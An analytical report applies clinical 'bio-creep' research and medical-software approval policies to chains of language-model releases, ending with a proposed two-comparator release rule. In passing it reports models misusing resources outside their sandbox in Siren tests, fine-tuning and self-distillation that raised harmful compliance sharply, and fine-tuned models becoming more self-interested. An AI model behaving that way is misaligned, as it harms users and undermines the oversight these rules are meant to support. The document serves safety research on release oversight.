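Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials. In the first trial, a drug beat placebo, and patients on placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. In each of the other ten, a new drug had to be shown to preserve at least half of the current standard's effect. They ran each set-up 1,000 times and counted how many series led to the approval of an ineffective drug (a placebo-to-drug ratio of 1.10 or less) or a harmful one (a ratio below 1). The table gives the highest rates of these approvals among the set-ups they tried.

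| How well a given drug works over time | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who respond varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| The share who respond falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |

Creep was rare when the constancy assumption held. In many set-ups with constant effects, no series led to the approval of an ineffective drug. Larger trials helped less when the share of responders was falling. Even with the largest trials, the highest rate of approving ineffective drugs was then 10.2%.

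The rates were low partly because these tests were hard to pass. When the old drug's effect is uncertain, the synthesis method compensates by requiring better results from the new drug. Everson-Stewart and Emerson calculate that pemetrexed, a real lung cancer drug, would have counted as non-inferior only if patients taking it had done very slightly better than those on the existing drug. When the researchers ignored the uncertainty about the old drug's effect in their simulations, an ineffective drug was approved in up to 48% of series and a harmful one in up to 36%.

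Another reason is that new drugs in most of the simulations came from a fixed population, so a weak standard didn't make the next candidate weaker. The researchers also tried series in which each new drug was on average slightly weaker than the current standard. In one set-up with a falling share of responders, this raised the proportion of series with an ineffective drug from zero to 23%, even with the correct statistical method. A fine-tuned model is probably more like the drugs in these series, because it starts from an earlier model's parameters.

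An error in the first trial can also affect the whole series. In one set-up, the first drug's estimated ratio averaged about 1.9 in the series that ended up approving an ineffective drug and about 1.7 in the other series. The true ratio was about 1.5. An inflated first estimate makes half of the effect look larger than it is, so later drugs can lose more than anyone realises. A margin in percentage points avoids this error if the developer runs the comparator again each time.

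*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) is more pessimistic. It finds that the risk may be great even when the constancy assumption holds, and that it depends on the choice of control, the margin and any bias in the estimate of the control's effect. Much of the disagreement may come from the studies' different definitions of failure. Everson-Stewart and Emerson count drugs that are hardly better than placebo, whereas the later study counts drugs that lose too much of the existing treatment's effect, such as a pneumonia antibiotic that is meaningfully worse than the best one available.

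The later definition suits safety claims better. Under the earlier one, a model would count as a failure only when it was about as unsafe as a helpful-only model. If the helpful-only model complied with 80% of harmful requests, compliance could rise from 5% to 40% over a series of models without any of them counting as a failure.

Simulation results depend on assumptions about new treatments, so researchers have also looked at real trials. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 completed non-inferiority trials registered between 2000 and 2007. To their surprise, the new treatments were on average slightly better than the old ones. They concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average", although worse treatments could still pass individual trials. Gladstone and Vach cite a separate analysis of 170 published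 trials, in which the average difference was close to zero.

This is good evidence against a general decline in medicine, but as Gladstone and Vach point out, it doesn't rule out a decline in one field. Nor do any of these averages track a particular treatment through its successors. Fleming is most worried about ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. For each, successive non-inferiority trials had led to the approval of more than a dozen antibiotics, some of which may not help patients.

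Doctors have since raised the same concern in other fields. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, describes stents and valves that manufacturers test only against earlier generations, often with margins that allow more than 1.5 times the comparator's rate of bad outcomes. Four successive comparisons, each with a margin of exactly 1.5, would allow about five times the original rate. In migraine prevention, Lev and colleagues warn that several similar new drugs could each pass a test against the previous one without anyone checking the first drug's effect. They want margins to be based at least partly on the comparator's own placebo-controlled trials. Neither source measures an actual decline.

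### What repeated fine-tuning does to safety

The clearest measurements in models come from Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn, using about 5,000 examples for each. After each step they rated the model's safety out of 100 by averaging its scores for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. They ran every method with five random seeds.

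| Method | Original | Medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lost 13.1 points in the first step, which any sensible test against the previous model would have caught. The SafeAnchor row looks much more like bio-creep. No single step lost more than 2.7 points, so a developer who allowed a three-point loss from the previous model would have accepted all five steps, ignoring sampling error. The total loss was 9.8 points, and the same margin measured against the original model would have stopped the series at the second step.

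SafeAnchor combines a moving reference with a fixed one. It blocks most parameter changes in the directions that matter most for safety, and it penalises divergence from the previous model on safety-related prompts. It also tests each new model on 200 harmful requests and briefly retrains it if its refusal rate falls more than 5% below the original model's. These measures slowed the decline without stopping it.

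The models are small and old, and a starting score of 91.4 looks high for this model, so the pattern of decline is better evidence than the scores themselves. The order of training made little difference. With ordinary fine-tuning, all six orders of the first three subjects ended with scores between 40.5 and 44.9. No step included the new safety training that a company would normally give a model before release, so these figures aren't estimates of how fast commercial models decline.

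*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a much faster cycle. In self-distillation, a model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees an extra cue, and the student learns to give the teacher's responses without it. The updated student then becomes the next teacher. The researchers used harmless cues, such as the word "Excellent", and 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely.

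A Phi-4 model's compliance with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94%, and a Qwen3 model's rose from 31% to 97%. Both models remained about as good at mathematics and following instructions.

Each round was a single training step on one response, with no safety test between rounds, so these rounds are not like successive releases. The researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest combined score on two harmfulness benchmarks, which makes the figures close to a worst case. Training on harmless requests caused the problem when a special search chose the requests, but not when they were randomly generated.

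### When most generations improve

A developer could reply that successive models usually get safer, so there is no reason to expect a decline. There is evidence for this. In Anthropic's Siren tests, Mythos 5.1 misused resources outside its sandbox less often than Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.2 did so less often still. In Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations, approved drugs also improved over time when new drugs varied widely, because some were much better than the first and became the standard.

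Even if the average change is zero, a series of models can drift a long way. Suppose the true harmful-compliance rate moves up or down at random by about one point per generation. After ten generations, the typical change is about 3.2 points, and there is a 26% chance that the last model is more than two points worse than the first. If each generation also improves by 0.3 points on average, that chance falls to about 6%. A small average improvement therefore makes a large decline much less likely, but only for the harms that are improving.

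The changes may not be random either. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares a real fine-tuning update with random changes of the same size to a model's parameters. In one run, the real update raised the rate of harmful responses in Korean by 14.1 points, as measured by an automatic safety classifier. The two random changes each moved the rate by only 0.3 points, one up and one down. If successive rounds of fine-tuning push in the same direction, their effects will add up faster than those of random changes.

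In another of its experiments, a model trained to summarise news got 8.2 points better at its task, while the Korean rate rose by 4.5 points. A developer who looked only at the task score would have seen a clear improvement.

Gains on one kind of safety test can hide losses on another. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares older and newer releases from four model families. For the GPT models, the success rate of text-only attacks fell by 4%, but the rate for attacks that combined text with other media, such as images, rose by 18%. The overall rate rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, which remained the safest family, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Two generations are too few to show a long-term trend, but a text-only test would have shown GPT becoming safer when attacks on it succeeded more often overall.

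An average can keep improving while one harm gets steadily worse. Suppose a developer tracks the average rate of ten harms, each starting at 5%. In every generation, nine of the rates fall by half a percentage point and the tenth rises by two points. After five generations, the average has fallen to 3.75%, but the tenth rate has tripled to 15%.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found such a case by fine-tuning two models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made them clearly more self-interested and more willing to carry out harmful requests. A single overall score would have missed the change because it was concentrated in a few of the traits measured.

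### Comparing the last model with the first

No published study appears to have followed a long series of released models, each tested against its predecessor, and then compared the last with the first on the same test. Guo and colleagues' five steps come closest, but those were fine-tunings in a laboratory. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor drift in self-improving models, ran only three improvement cycles per task. It is therefore mostly unknown whether commercial models have gradually worsened on any particular harm.

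Comparing the latest model with the original can reveal losses too small to detect reliably from one generation to the next. Suppose the harmful-compliance rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.3 percentage points in each of ten generations. With 2,500 requests per model, an ordinary significance test has about a 7% chance of detecting the first rise, and the first successor passes a two-point non-inferiority test 78% of the time. Comparing the original with the tenth successor, whose rate is 8%, detects the increase about 99% of the time.

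Small losses can also add up when clinical researchers test how far they can shorten a course of treatment. They could run a chain of trials, comparing 18 days with 20, then 16 with 18, and so on down to 8. If they accepted a drop of up to 10 percentage points in the cure rate in each of the six trials, the total drop could reach 60 points. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* (Quartagno, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes a single trial that assigns patients to all seven durations. Researchers then fit a curve to the cure rates and look for the shortest duration whose cure rate is within 10 points of the rate at 20 days.

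A developer who has kept earlier models can do much the same by running them all on the same requests, with the same judge. The set needs new requests to cover new kinds of attack, as well as old ones to catch faults that the developer used to test for and that new requests might miss.

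## Approval rules for a series of model updates

Comparing the first model with the latest one reveals a decline only after it has reached users. To prevent such declines, a developer needs a rule specifying which earlier models each update must match and how strong the evidence must be. The closest published work on such rules is about medical software.

The FDA historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed that a manufacturer could write a plan for future changes and then release any update that followed the plan, with no further review. The proposal didn't specify how to decide which updates are good enough. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) simulated several rules to see whether they would allow bio-creep.

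One example is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with a blockage that it flags, was 87%. Its specificity, the share of patients without a blockage that it does not flag, was 89%. The manufacturer might want to retrain it on more scans, which could raise one of these figures and lower the other.

### The acceptability test

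An update is acceptable compared with a reference model if it is better on at least one measure and not worse on any by more than a set margin. The simulations used sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of five percentage points for each. If the reference scores 80% on both, an update with 76% sensitivity and 83% specificity is acceptable, but one with 79% on both is not, because it improves neither.

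A series of acceptable updates can still make a model worse. Suppose a model starts with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and each update lowers one measure by 2.5 percentage points and raises the other by 1.25, alternating which one falls. After the first update, sensitivity is 77.5% and specificity is 81.25%. After the second, both are 78.75%. Each update is acceptable compared with its predecessor, but the second is worse than the original on both measures. With only one measure, this could happen only through errors in the tests, because every update would have to beat the last.

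The simplest policies differ only in the reference model:

- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Fixed** keeps the first model forever.
- **Baseline** approves any update that is acceptable compared with the first model.
- **Reset** approves any update that is acceptable compared with the last approved model. (It resets the comparator and has nothing to do with the training anchor.)

Baseline and Reset allow a 5% chance of error in each test. Neither limits the errors that build up over many tests.

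Every policy that runs tests uses only data collected after the manufacturer proposed the update, because the update may have been trained on earlier data. An update that doesn't pass immediately can wait for a set number of periods while more data arrive. The statistical threshold is stricter to account for the repeated tests.

### How BAC spends its error budget

The more careful policies use a broader definition of a mistake. A bad approval is the approval of an update that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model, even if it is acceptable compared with the latest. The policy called BAC, for "bad approval count", limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent periods. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 periods. BAC works as follows:

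1. The manufacturer proposes an update, and BAC gives it a share of the error budget. If there is one proposal per period and all get equal shares, each share is about 1.3%.
2. When new data arrive, BAC compares the update with the oldest approved model, using the update's share as the allowed chance of error.
3. If the update passes, BAC compares it with the next oldest approved model, and so on up to the current one. At the first failure it stops, and the update can try again with more data until its waiting time runs out.
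4. An update that passes every comparison replaces the current model.
5. Once a test is old enough to drop out of the window, its share of the budget becomes available again.

BAC doesn't have to divide an update's share among the comparisons. If there are four approved models and the update is unacceptable compared with the second and the fourth, it would have to wrongly pass the comparison with the second to be approved, and the chance of that is at most 1.3%. The same argument works for any number of earlier models. Adding up the shares of all the updates in the window gives the limit of 0.2.

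The window length is a compromise. With an infinite window, BAC would limit the number of bad approvals over the product's whole life, but the budget would never renew, and later updates would have almost no chance of passing. With a window of 15 periods, the budget renews, but bad approvals can accumulate from one window to the next. Over 200 periods, the limit allows between two and three.

### Earning budget back

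BAC can be too strict for a manufacturer whose models are improving quickly. BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", gives such a manufacturer a larger budget. It labels an approved model a benchmark if tests show that it is at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on at least one, with no margin for loss. The limit on bad approvals is then

expected bad approvals in the window ≤ α · (1 + expected new benchmarks in the window)

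When α is 0.2, two new benchmarks raise the limit from 0.2 to 0.6. A second limit of the same kind applies to the number of models that BABR wrongly labels as benchmarks.

Feng and colleagues rewarded benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other. That wouldn't work with benchmarks, because each one has to improve on the last.

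### What happened in the simulations

The numbers below come from the preprint, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, because the journal article presents its results as graphs and puts the summary figures in a supplement. The article's text describes the same simulations and the same pattern.

In one simulation, proposals alternated between losses and gains, as in the example above, and slowly got worse over 200 periods. In another, proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternately declined and improved every ten periods, up to period 100. The table gives averages over 50 runs. The number of approved models includes the first one.

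| Policy | Worsening proposals: models approved | Final sensitivity / specificity | Rising and falling proposals: models approved | Final sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 78.8% / 78.7% | 1 | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Blind | Not reported | Became useless | 99 | 71.1% / 71.2% |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 77.9% / 77.8% | 43.4 | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| Reset | 9.9 | 71.5% / 71.9% | 3.7 | 80.1% / 80.1% |
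| BAC | 2.0 | 77.8% / 78.1% | 2.9 | 79.9% / 79.9% |
| BABR | 1.9 | 77.7% / 78.2% | 2.9 | 79.9% / 79.9% |

The Reset rule failed when proposals slowly worsened, approving about nine updates and losing roughly seven points on both measures. The Baseline rule lost only about one point, because after two steps the proposals were worse than the first model on both measures and no longer met the requirement to improve at least one of them.

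Baseline failed when the quality of proposed models rose and then fell. The first model was so weak that almost every later one beat it, so Baseline kept approving updates even as quality fell. Comparing updates only with the first model doesn't protect later gains, and comparing them only with the last model lets small losses build up. BAC avoided both problems because it compares each update with every model it has approved.

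Reset's good result in the second simulation also depended on the requirement to improve something. Proposals that got worse on both measures failed that requirement immediately. A plain non-inferiority test against the last release has no such requirement and could have allowed the decline.

Careful policies are slower to adopt good updates. In a simulation where each proposal came from retraining on more data, every policy except Fixed ended with a sensitivity above 95%. Averaged over the whole run, though, sensitivity was 92.2% with Blind, 84.0% with Reset and 82.5% with BAC. When each proposal was four points better than the last approved model, the averages were 79.0% for Blind, 77.1% for Reset, 75.7% for BABR and 75.3% for BAC. BABR's extra budget therefore made little difference even under the conditions that suited it best. (The article's text gives a final gap of 4% between Reset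 and BABR in this simulation, but the preprint's table has both ending at 80.2%.)

### Where the guarantees stop

These are simulations of simple classifiers with two measures. The definitions allow more measures, but an update then has to pass on each of them, which makes approval harder. The policies also need a steady supply of new data that represent current patients and have reliable labels. This is unrealistic for some products. For example, a blood test that predicts cancer may change which patients doctors investigate, and so which cancers they find.

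The guarantees also depend on conditions staying much the same. BAC still worked when conditions changed but the models' ranking didn't. When the ranking kept changing, BAC approved updates that looked better at the time and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. A bad approval can then no longer be clearly defined, because an update that is worse today may be better next month.

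BAC and BABR also cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. Replying to other statisticians in their *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software”* (2021), they agreed that the policies would need substantial extensions before anyone could judge whether they were safe in practice. They added that harmless-looking policies had allowed bio-creep in simulations even though the data were representative and stable.

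### Changing conditions and reused test data

Feng continued this work with FDA scientists in a project that began in December 2020 and is described in the FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*. The project aimed to keep updated software reliable as medical practice changes and to find a safe way to test many updates on the same data.

Keeping the first model isn't safe either when conditions change. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) trained a model to predict star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews written in January 2008. By 2018 its average error had grown from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Her method runs several approval policies side by side and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It can also decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty.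 If conditions change by no more than an assumed amount per period, the method keeps the average loss below that penalty plus a margin.

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a different method, which keeps the original model permanently in use. The method combines the original model's predictions with those of an updated one, and adjusts the weights as patients' outcomes become known. Feng and colleagues prove that the combination's average loss can exceed the original's by at most a margin chosen in advance, however conditions change. The proof requires that the method can always return to the original model. When predicting chronic lung disease in hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020, the original model ranked a patient with the disease above one without it 90.4% of the time, and the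 combination did so about 92.4% of the time.

This guarantee is relative to the original model, so if the original gets worse as conditions change, the combination may too. It also relies on learning the correct answer for each patient soon afterwards, whereas a chatbot developer rarely finds out whether an answer helped someone do harm.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) examines a developer who tests successive updates on the same data. In a simulation, the first model was already the best possible, and the developer looked for changes that happened to do well on a test set of 100 cases. With 50 updates and a 10% chance of error in each test, the tests approved at least one inferior update in 75% of runs. They indicated that the model's ranking accuracy had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

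One remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. With one yes or no per test, there are two possible second updates, four possible third updates, and so on, which makes 1,023 possible tests for ten updates. Dividing the error budget equally among them protects against any strategy the developer uses. Equal division is very strict, so the method passes an approved update's share on to later tests. In a simulation with 15 tests and mostly good updates, equal division approved two updates on average, while the methods that passed shares on approved between 4.5 and 5.5.

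### Recent rules for language-model systems

In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) found a way to allow an unlimited number of updates. They study language-model agents that analyse data and decide, for example, whether two drug products are equivalent. An update may make the agent declare equivalence too readily. In one earlier benchmark, switching the underlying model from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the false positive rate from 8% to 78%.

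Their rule gives update number r a share of the error budget equal to 6/(π²r²). The first update gets 61%, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%, and the shares never total more than 100%. With a budget of 0.5%, there is at most a 0.5% chance of ever deploying a version whose false-positive rate is above the limit in the tested scenarios. They tried the rule on two agents, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing ten updates in each run. False-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without any check, but stayed at or below 4.5% with the rule.

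Losses can't build up under this rule because every version has to meet the same absolute limit. Shrinking shares are practical because the researchers can generate as much simulated test data as they need, whereas testing under BAC has to wait for new patients.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) proposes keeping the current model unless a new one is shown to be non-inferior, meaning no worse than the current model by more than a set margin, on every task or group of users. The common practice is to release an update unless a test detects harm. In a simulation with 32 groups, one of which was harmed by slightly more than the margin, the common practice released the harmful update 99.7% of the time and the non-inferiority rule released it 2.6% of the time.

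Searching among candidates was just as dangerous. When 100 harmful candidates went through the same release test with no correction for multiple testing, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error budget among them reduced this to 3.0%. But when Zhang and colleagues tried their rule on real models that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the old model in every run because the tests were too small. The rule also compares each candidate only with the current model, so it doesn't prevent bio-creep.

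### A two-comparator rule for fine-tuned models

No one appears to have tested an approval policy on a long series of fine-tuned language models. The following rule is an extrapolation from the work on medical software. It keeps BAC's protection against both kinds of decline but needs fewer comparisons:

1. Keep the first release and the best release so far in working order, with their original system prompts and safeguards. If different releases are best on different harms, keep one for each.
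2. Run each candidate and both comparators on the same new requests.
3. Approve the candidate only if the test shows that its harmful-compliance rate is within one limit of the first release's and within another limit of the best release's.
4. Replace the best release only when a test shows that the new model is safer, with no margin for loss.
5. Charge every candidate that takes the release test to a fixed error budget, including those that fail.
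6. Carry out a full assessment when the budget runs out or after a set time, whichever comes first.

Under this rule, losses can't add up from one release to the next unless a test result is wrong, because the best release changes only when a safer one replaces it. If the best release really is at least as safe as the first, a candidate at most two points worse than the best is also at most two points worse than the first. The comparison with the first release therefore adds little unless its limit is tighter, though it does guard against a model that became the "best" through a lucky test result.

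The rule doesn't require an improvement in safety, because most updates aim at capability and an equally safe update should be able to pass. It therefore lacks the requirement that made Baseline so effective against slowly worsening proposals. A candidate can now use up the whole margin without improving safety, so the margin has to be a loss the developer would accept permanently.

Harmful compliance needs a second measure, just as a diagnostic test's sensitivity needs specificity. If harmful compliance were the only measure, a model that refused nearly everything would become the best release, and no useful model could match it. The natural second measure is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses, with its own limits.

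### Five generations under three rules

Suppose the first release complies with 8% of harmful requests. The first candidate complies with 5%, and the rate rises by one percentage point with each later candidate. The developer allows a candidate's rate to be less than two points higher than that of the last or best release, and less than one point higher than that of the first. The table assumes that every test result is correct and that the developer's decisions don't affect which candidates come next.

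| Generation | Candidate's rate | Last release only | First release only | First and best releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Approve | Approve | Approve; becomes the best release |
| 2 | 6% | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | 7% | Approve | Approve | Reject: two points above the best |
| 4 | 8% | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| 5 | 9% | Approve | Reject: one point above the first | Reject |
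| Rate of the model in use at the end | | 9% | 8% | 6% |

If the developer compares each update only with the last release, it ends up with a model that is less safe than the first. If it compares each update only with the first release, it loses the whole improvement. Under the two-comparator rule, it loses one point of a three-point gain.

In this series, the comparison with the best release alone determines the approval decisions after the first generation. If the first candidate had instead complied with 9.5% of requests, the first release would still have been the best. That candidate would have passed the two-point limit but failed the one-point limit.

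Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the developer allows a 10% total chance of error over ten attempts, or 1% per attempt. As with BAC, each of the two comparisons can use the full 1%. If a candidate also complies with 60% of the requests on which the best release failed, the test needs about 6,500 requests to give the second-generation model a 90% chance of passing. With that many requests, the third-generation model, which is worse than the best release by exactly the margin, has a 1% chance of passing.

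A developer whose third candidate fails will probably adjust it and try again. If five versions are all at 7% and each gets a new test, the chance that at least one passes is about 5%. If the developer had allowed the usual 2.5% for each test without counting attempts, the chance would have been about 12%. To save the budget, the developer can compare versions on a separate set of requests and send only the most promising one to the release test.

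### Costs and objections

Ten attempts with new requests each time would take 65,000 requests, each answered by three models. People wouldn't need to judge the requests that all three plainly refuse, which extends the saving described in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*.

Reusing the requests would reduce the number needed. If a separate team kept them secret and told the training team only whether each candidate passed, dividing the allowed error probability equally among the 1,023 possible tests would give each about 0.01%. One set of about 12,500 requests would then cover all ten attempts, with separate new requests for deciding when to replace the best release. But any leak would undermine the protection, and the requests would become outdated as attackers' methods changed.

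Renewing the budget after each full assessment adds another 10% risk of a wrong approval. The shrinking shares that Sun and colleagues used would keep the total risk at 10% forever. With those shares, the tenth attempt in the example would need about 10,000 new requests and the hundredth about 16,000. This is a modest increase for a developer who can write good new requests, but for some harms only a few experts can write them.

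One objection is that the rule rejects useful models. The third-generation candidate is safer than the first release, and it may be far more capable than the model in use. The developer can still release it openly, as an exception, but if exceptions become routine, losses can build up as they do under Reset.

An old release can also look safe because it was incapable. If the first model couldn't carry out a cyberattack even when it tried, its success rate would be zero, and any capable successor might fail the comparison. An absolute limit makes more sense for such a harm than a comparison with the first release.

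Changing conditions are the hardest problem. Running all three models on current requests shows how they compare today, but the release that was best against last year's attacks may not be best against this year's. The full assessment should therefore run every stored release on new requests and choose the best again. It should also look for harms that the release test doesn't measure, since these can get worse even when a candidate passes both comparisons.

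## Rules that let a developer rely on an earlier model's assessment

A full assessment is slow and expensive, so a developer has good reason to skip parts of it when a new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows this, and American regulators have long allowed something similar for medical devices. AI companies' own safety policies contain looser versions. The protection such a rule gives depends on which earlier models a developer may use for comparison, how much worse the new model may be, and whether a model that passed by comparison can be used to assess the next one.

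### The EU's "similarly safe" models

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it was published on 10 July 2025 and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models.

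Before releasing such a model, a developer has to identify the large-scale risks it poses, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and start again. The risks always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, major cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

Appendix 2 of the Code offers a lighter route for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares it with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. To serve as the reference, a model must meet three conditions:

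1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with acceptable results and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
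3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must meet three conditions. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm. Second, it must score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, although the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the developer must know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and have no other reason to think the risk has risen.

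A model that meets these conditions is exempt from several duties:

| Duty | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model | For each risk on which it is similarly safe |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the model's reasoning and any helpful-only version | For each risk on which it is similarly safe |
| Update the AI Office's report at least every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable | Only if it is similarly safe on every risk identified |
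| Publish a summary of that report | If it is similarly safe |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | Only if all the company's models are similarly safe |

The developer still has to send the AI Office a report explaining how both models meet the conditions. But the exemptions remove outsiders who might have found a difference the developer missed. The last condition also counts only differences that someone knows about or has reason to suspect, so a developer who looks less hard will know of fewer. The Code partly offsets this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information.

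### A margin without a number

The Code therefore has two margins that work in opposite directions. The negligible margin of error lets a new model score slightly higher than the reference and still pass. The safety margin makes passing harder when the evidence is uncertain. The Code doesn't give a number for either, whereas drug regulators expect researchers to state M2, the largest acceptable loss, before a trial begins.

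Suppose the reference model gets 60% of 500 benchmark questions right and the new model gets 61%. If the results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +7 percentage points. Developers could treat this result as a negligible one-point difference or as a possible seven-point increase that rules the new model out. The rule needs some allowance for error because the new model has to pass on every benchmark. Without it, an equally capable model tested on ten independent benchmarks would score no higher than the reference on all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts.

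The benchmarks measure what a model can do, but a safety claim also depends on what it tends to do. A new model with the same abilities as the reference passes the benchmark condition even if it complies with 9% of harmful requests and the reference complies with only 5%. Only the condition about known differences could then prevent the developer from relying on the earlier assessment, and the Code doesn't say how large an increase must be to count as "material".

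The benchmark condition excludes most flagship releases, because they nearly always score higher than their predecessors on at least one benchmark. The lighter route is probably most useful for smaller, cheaper models and retrained versions of existing ones. Excluding most flagship releases limits the harm a vague margin can do, but it also means that a more capable model usually can't use the route even if its safeguards are much better.

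### Why the Code blocks chains

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, then releases B as similarly safe to A. It now wants to release C as similarly safe to B. B can serve as the reference only if it was on the market before July 2025 or completed the full assessment. B skipped the outside evaluation, so it doesn't appear to qualify, and the developer has to compare C with A.

The Code doesn't state this outright, but if A loses its status as a reference, the Code may require B's developer to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. That wording makes sense only if B hadn't already completed the process. A developer could still argue that B had, because Measure 1.2 defines the process as four steps (identifying, analysing, judging and reducing risks) and B went through all four with a permitted exemption.

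Blocking the chain prevents the simplest form of bio-creep. The rule resembles the Baseline policy that Feng and colleagues simulated and, like that policy, does not protect later gains. Appendix 2 does not require a developer to use its safer model as the reference, so a developer with two fully assessed models, one complying with 3% of harmful requests and the other with 6%, may choose the second.

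The developer can also create a new reference at any time by completing the full assessment. This assessment measures a model against risk levels the developer has defined and doesn't require it to match any predecessor, so each fully assessed model can be worse than the last until one reaches the limit.

Models released before the Code was published can serve as references even if they never went through the full assessment. The chairs of the drafting group named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. This is a sensible transitional rule, since there would otherwise have been no references at first. But it has no expiry date, so the developer of a small model that has only now caught up with a 2025 flagship could still use that flagship as a reference.

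If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or meet all the requirements the developer had skipped. If a serious incident in March showed that A's risks were unacceptable, B's developer could have until September to complete the missing tests. Other duties may apply sooner. Under the Code, an incident involving a reference model is a reason to update the report on B within a reasonable time, and if B's own risks are unacceptable, the developer has to restrict or withdraw B, or otherwise make its risks acceptable.

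### Chains of medical devices

American law on medical devices allows the kind of chain that the Code blocks. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a new device after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, it must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The law sets no general numerical margin for equivalence.

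The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and this chain can go back to devices sold before the law took effect in May 1976. Those devices have the same role as AI models from before July 2025, except that any number of comparisons can link a new device to them.

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of an artificial hip that its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled in 2010, and found 95 different devices over more than five decades. The case shows how far a product can get from the devices that started its chain, but it can't show how often long chains lead to bad devices, because they chose this hip for having failed.

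Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped such ancestries for AI devices in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*. More than a third of the devices they studied had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI. A comparison with such a predicate may reveal little about faults specific to AI, such as poor performance on patients unlike those in the training data. The study didn't measure harm to patients.

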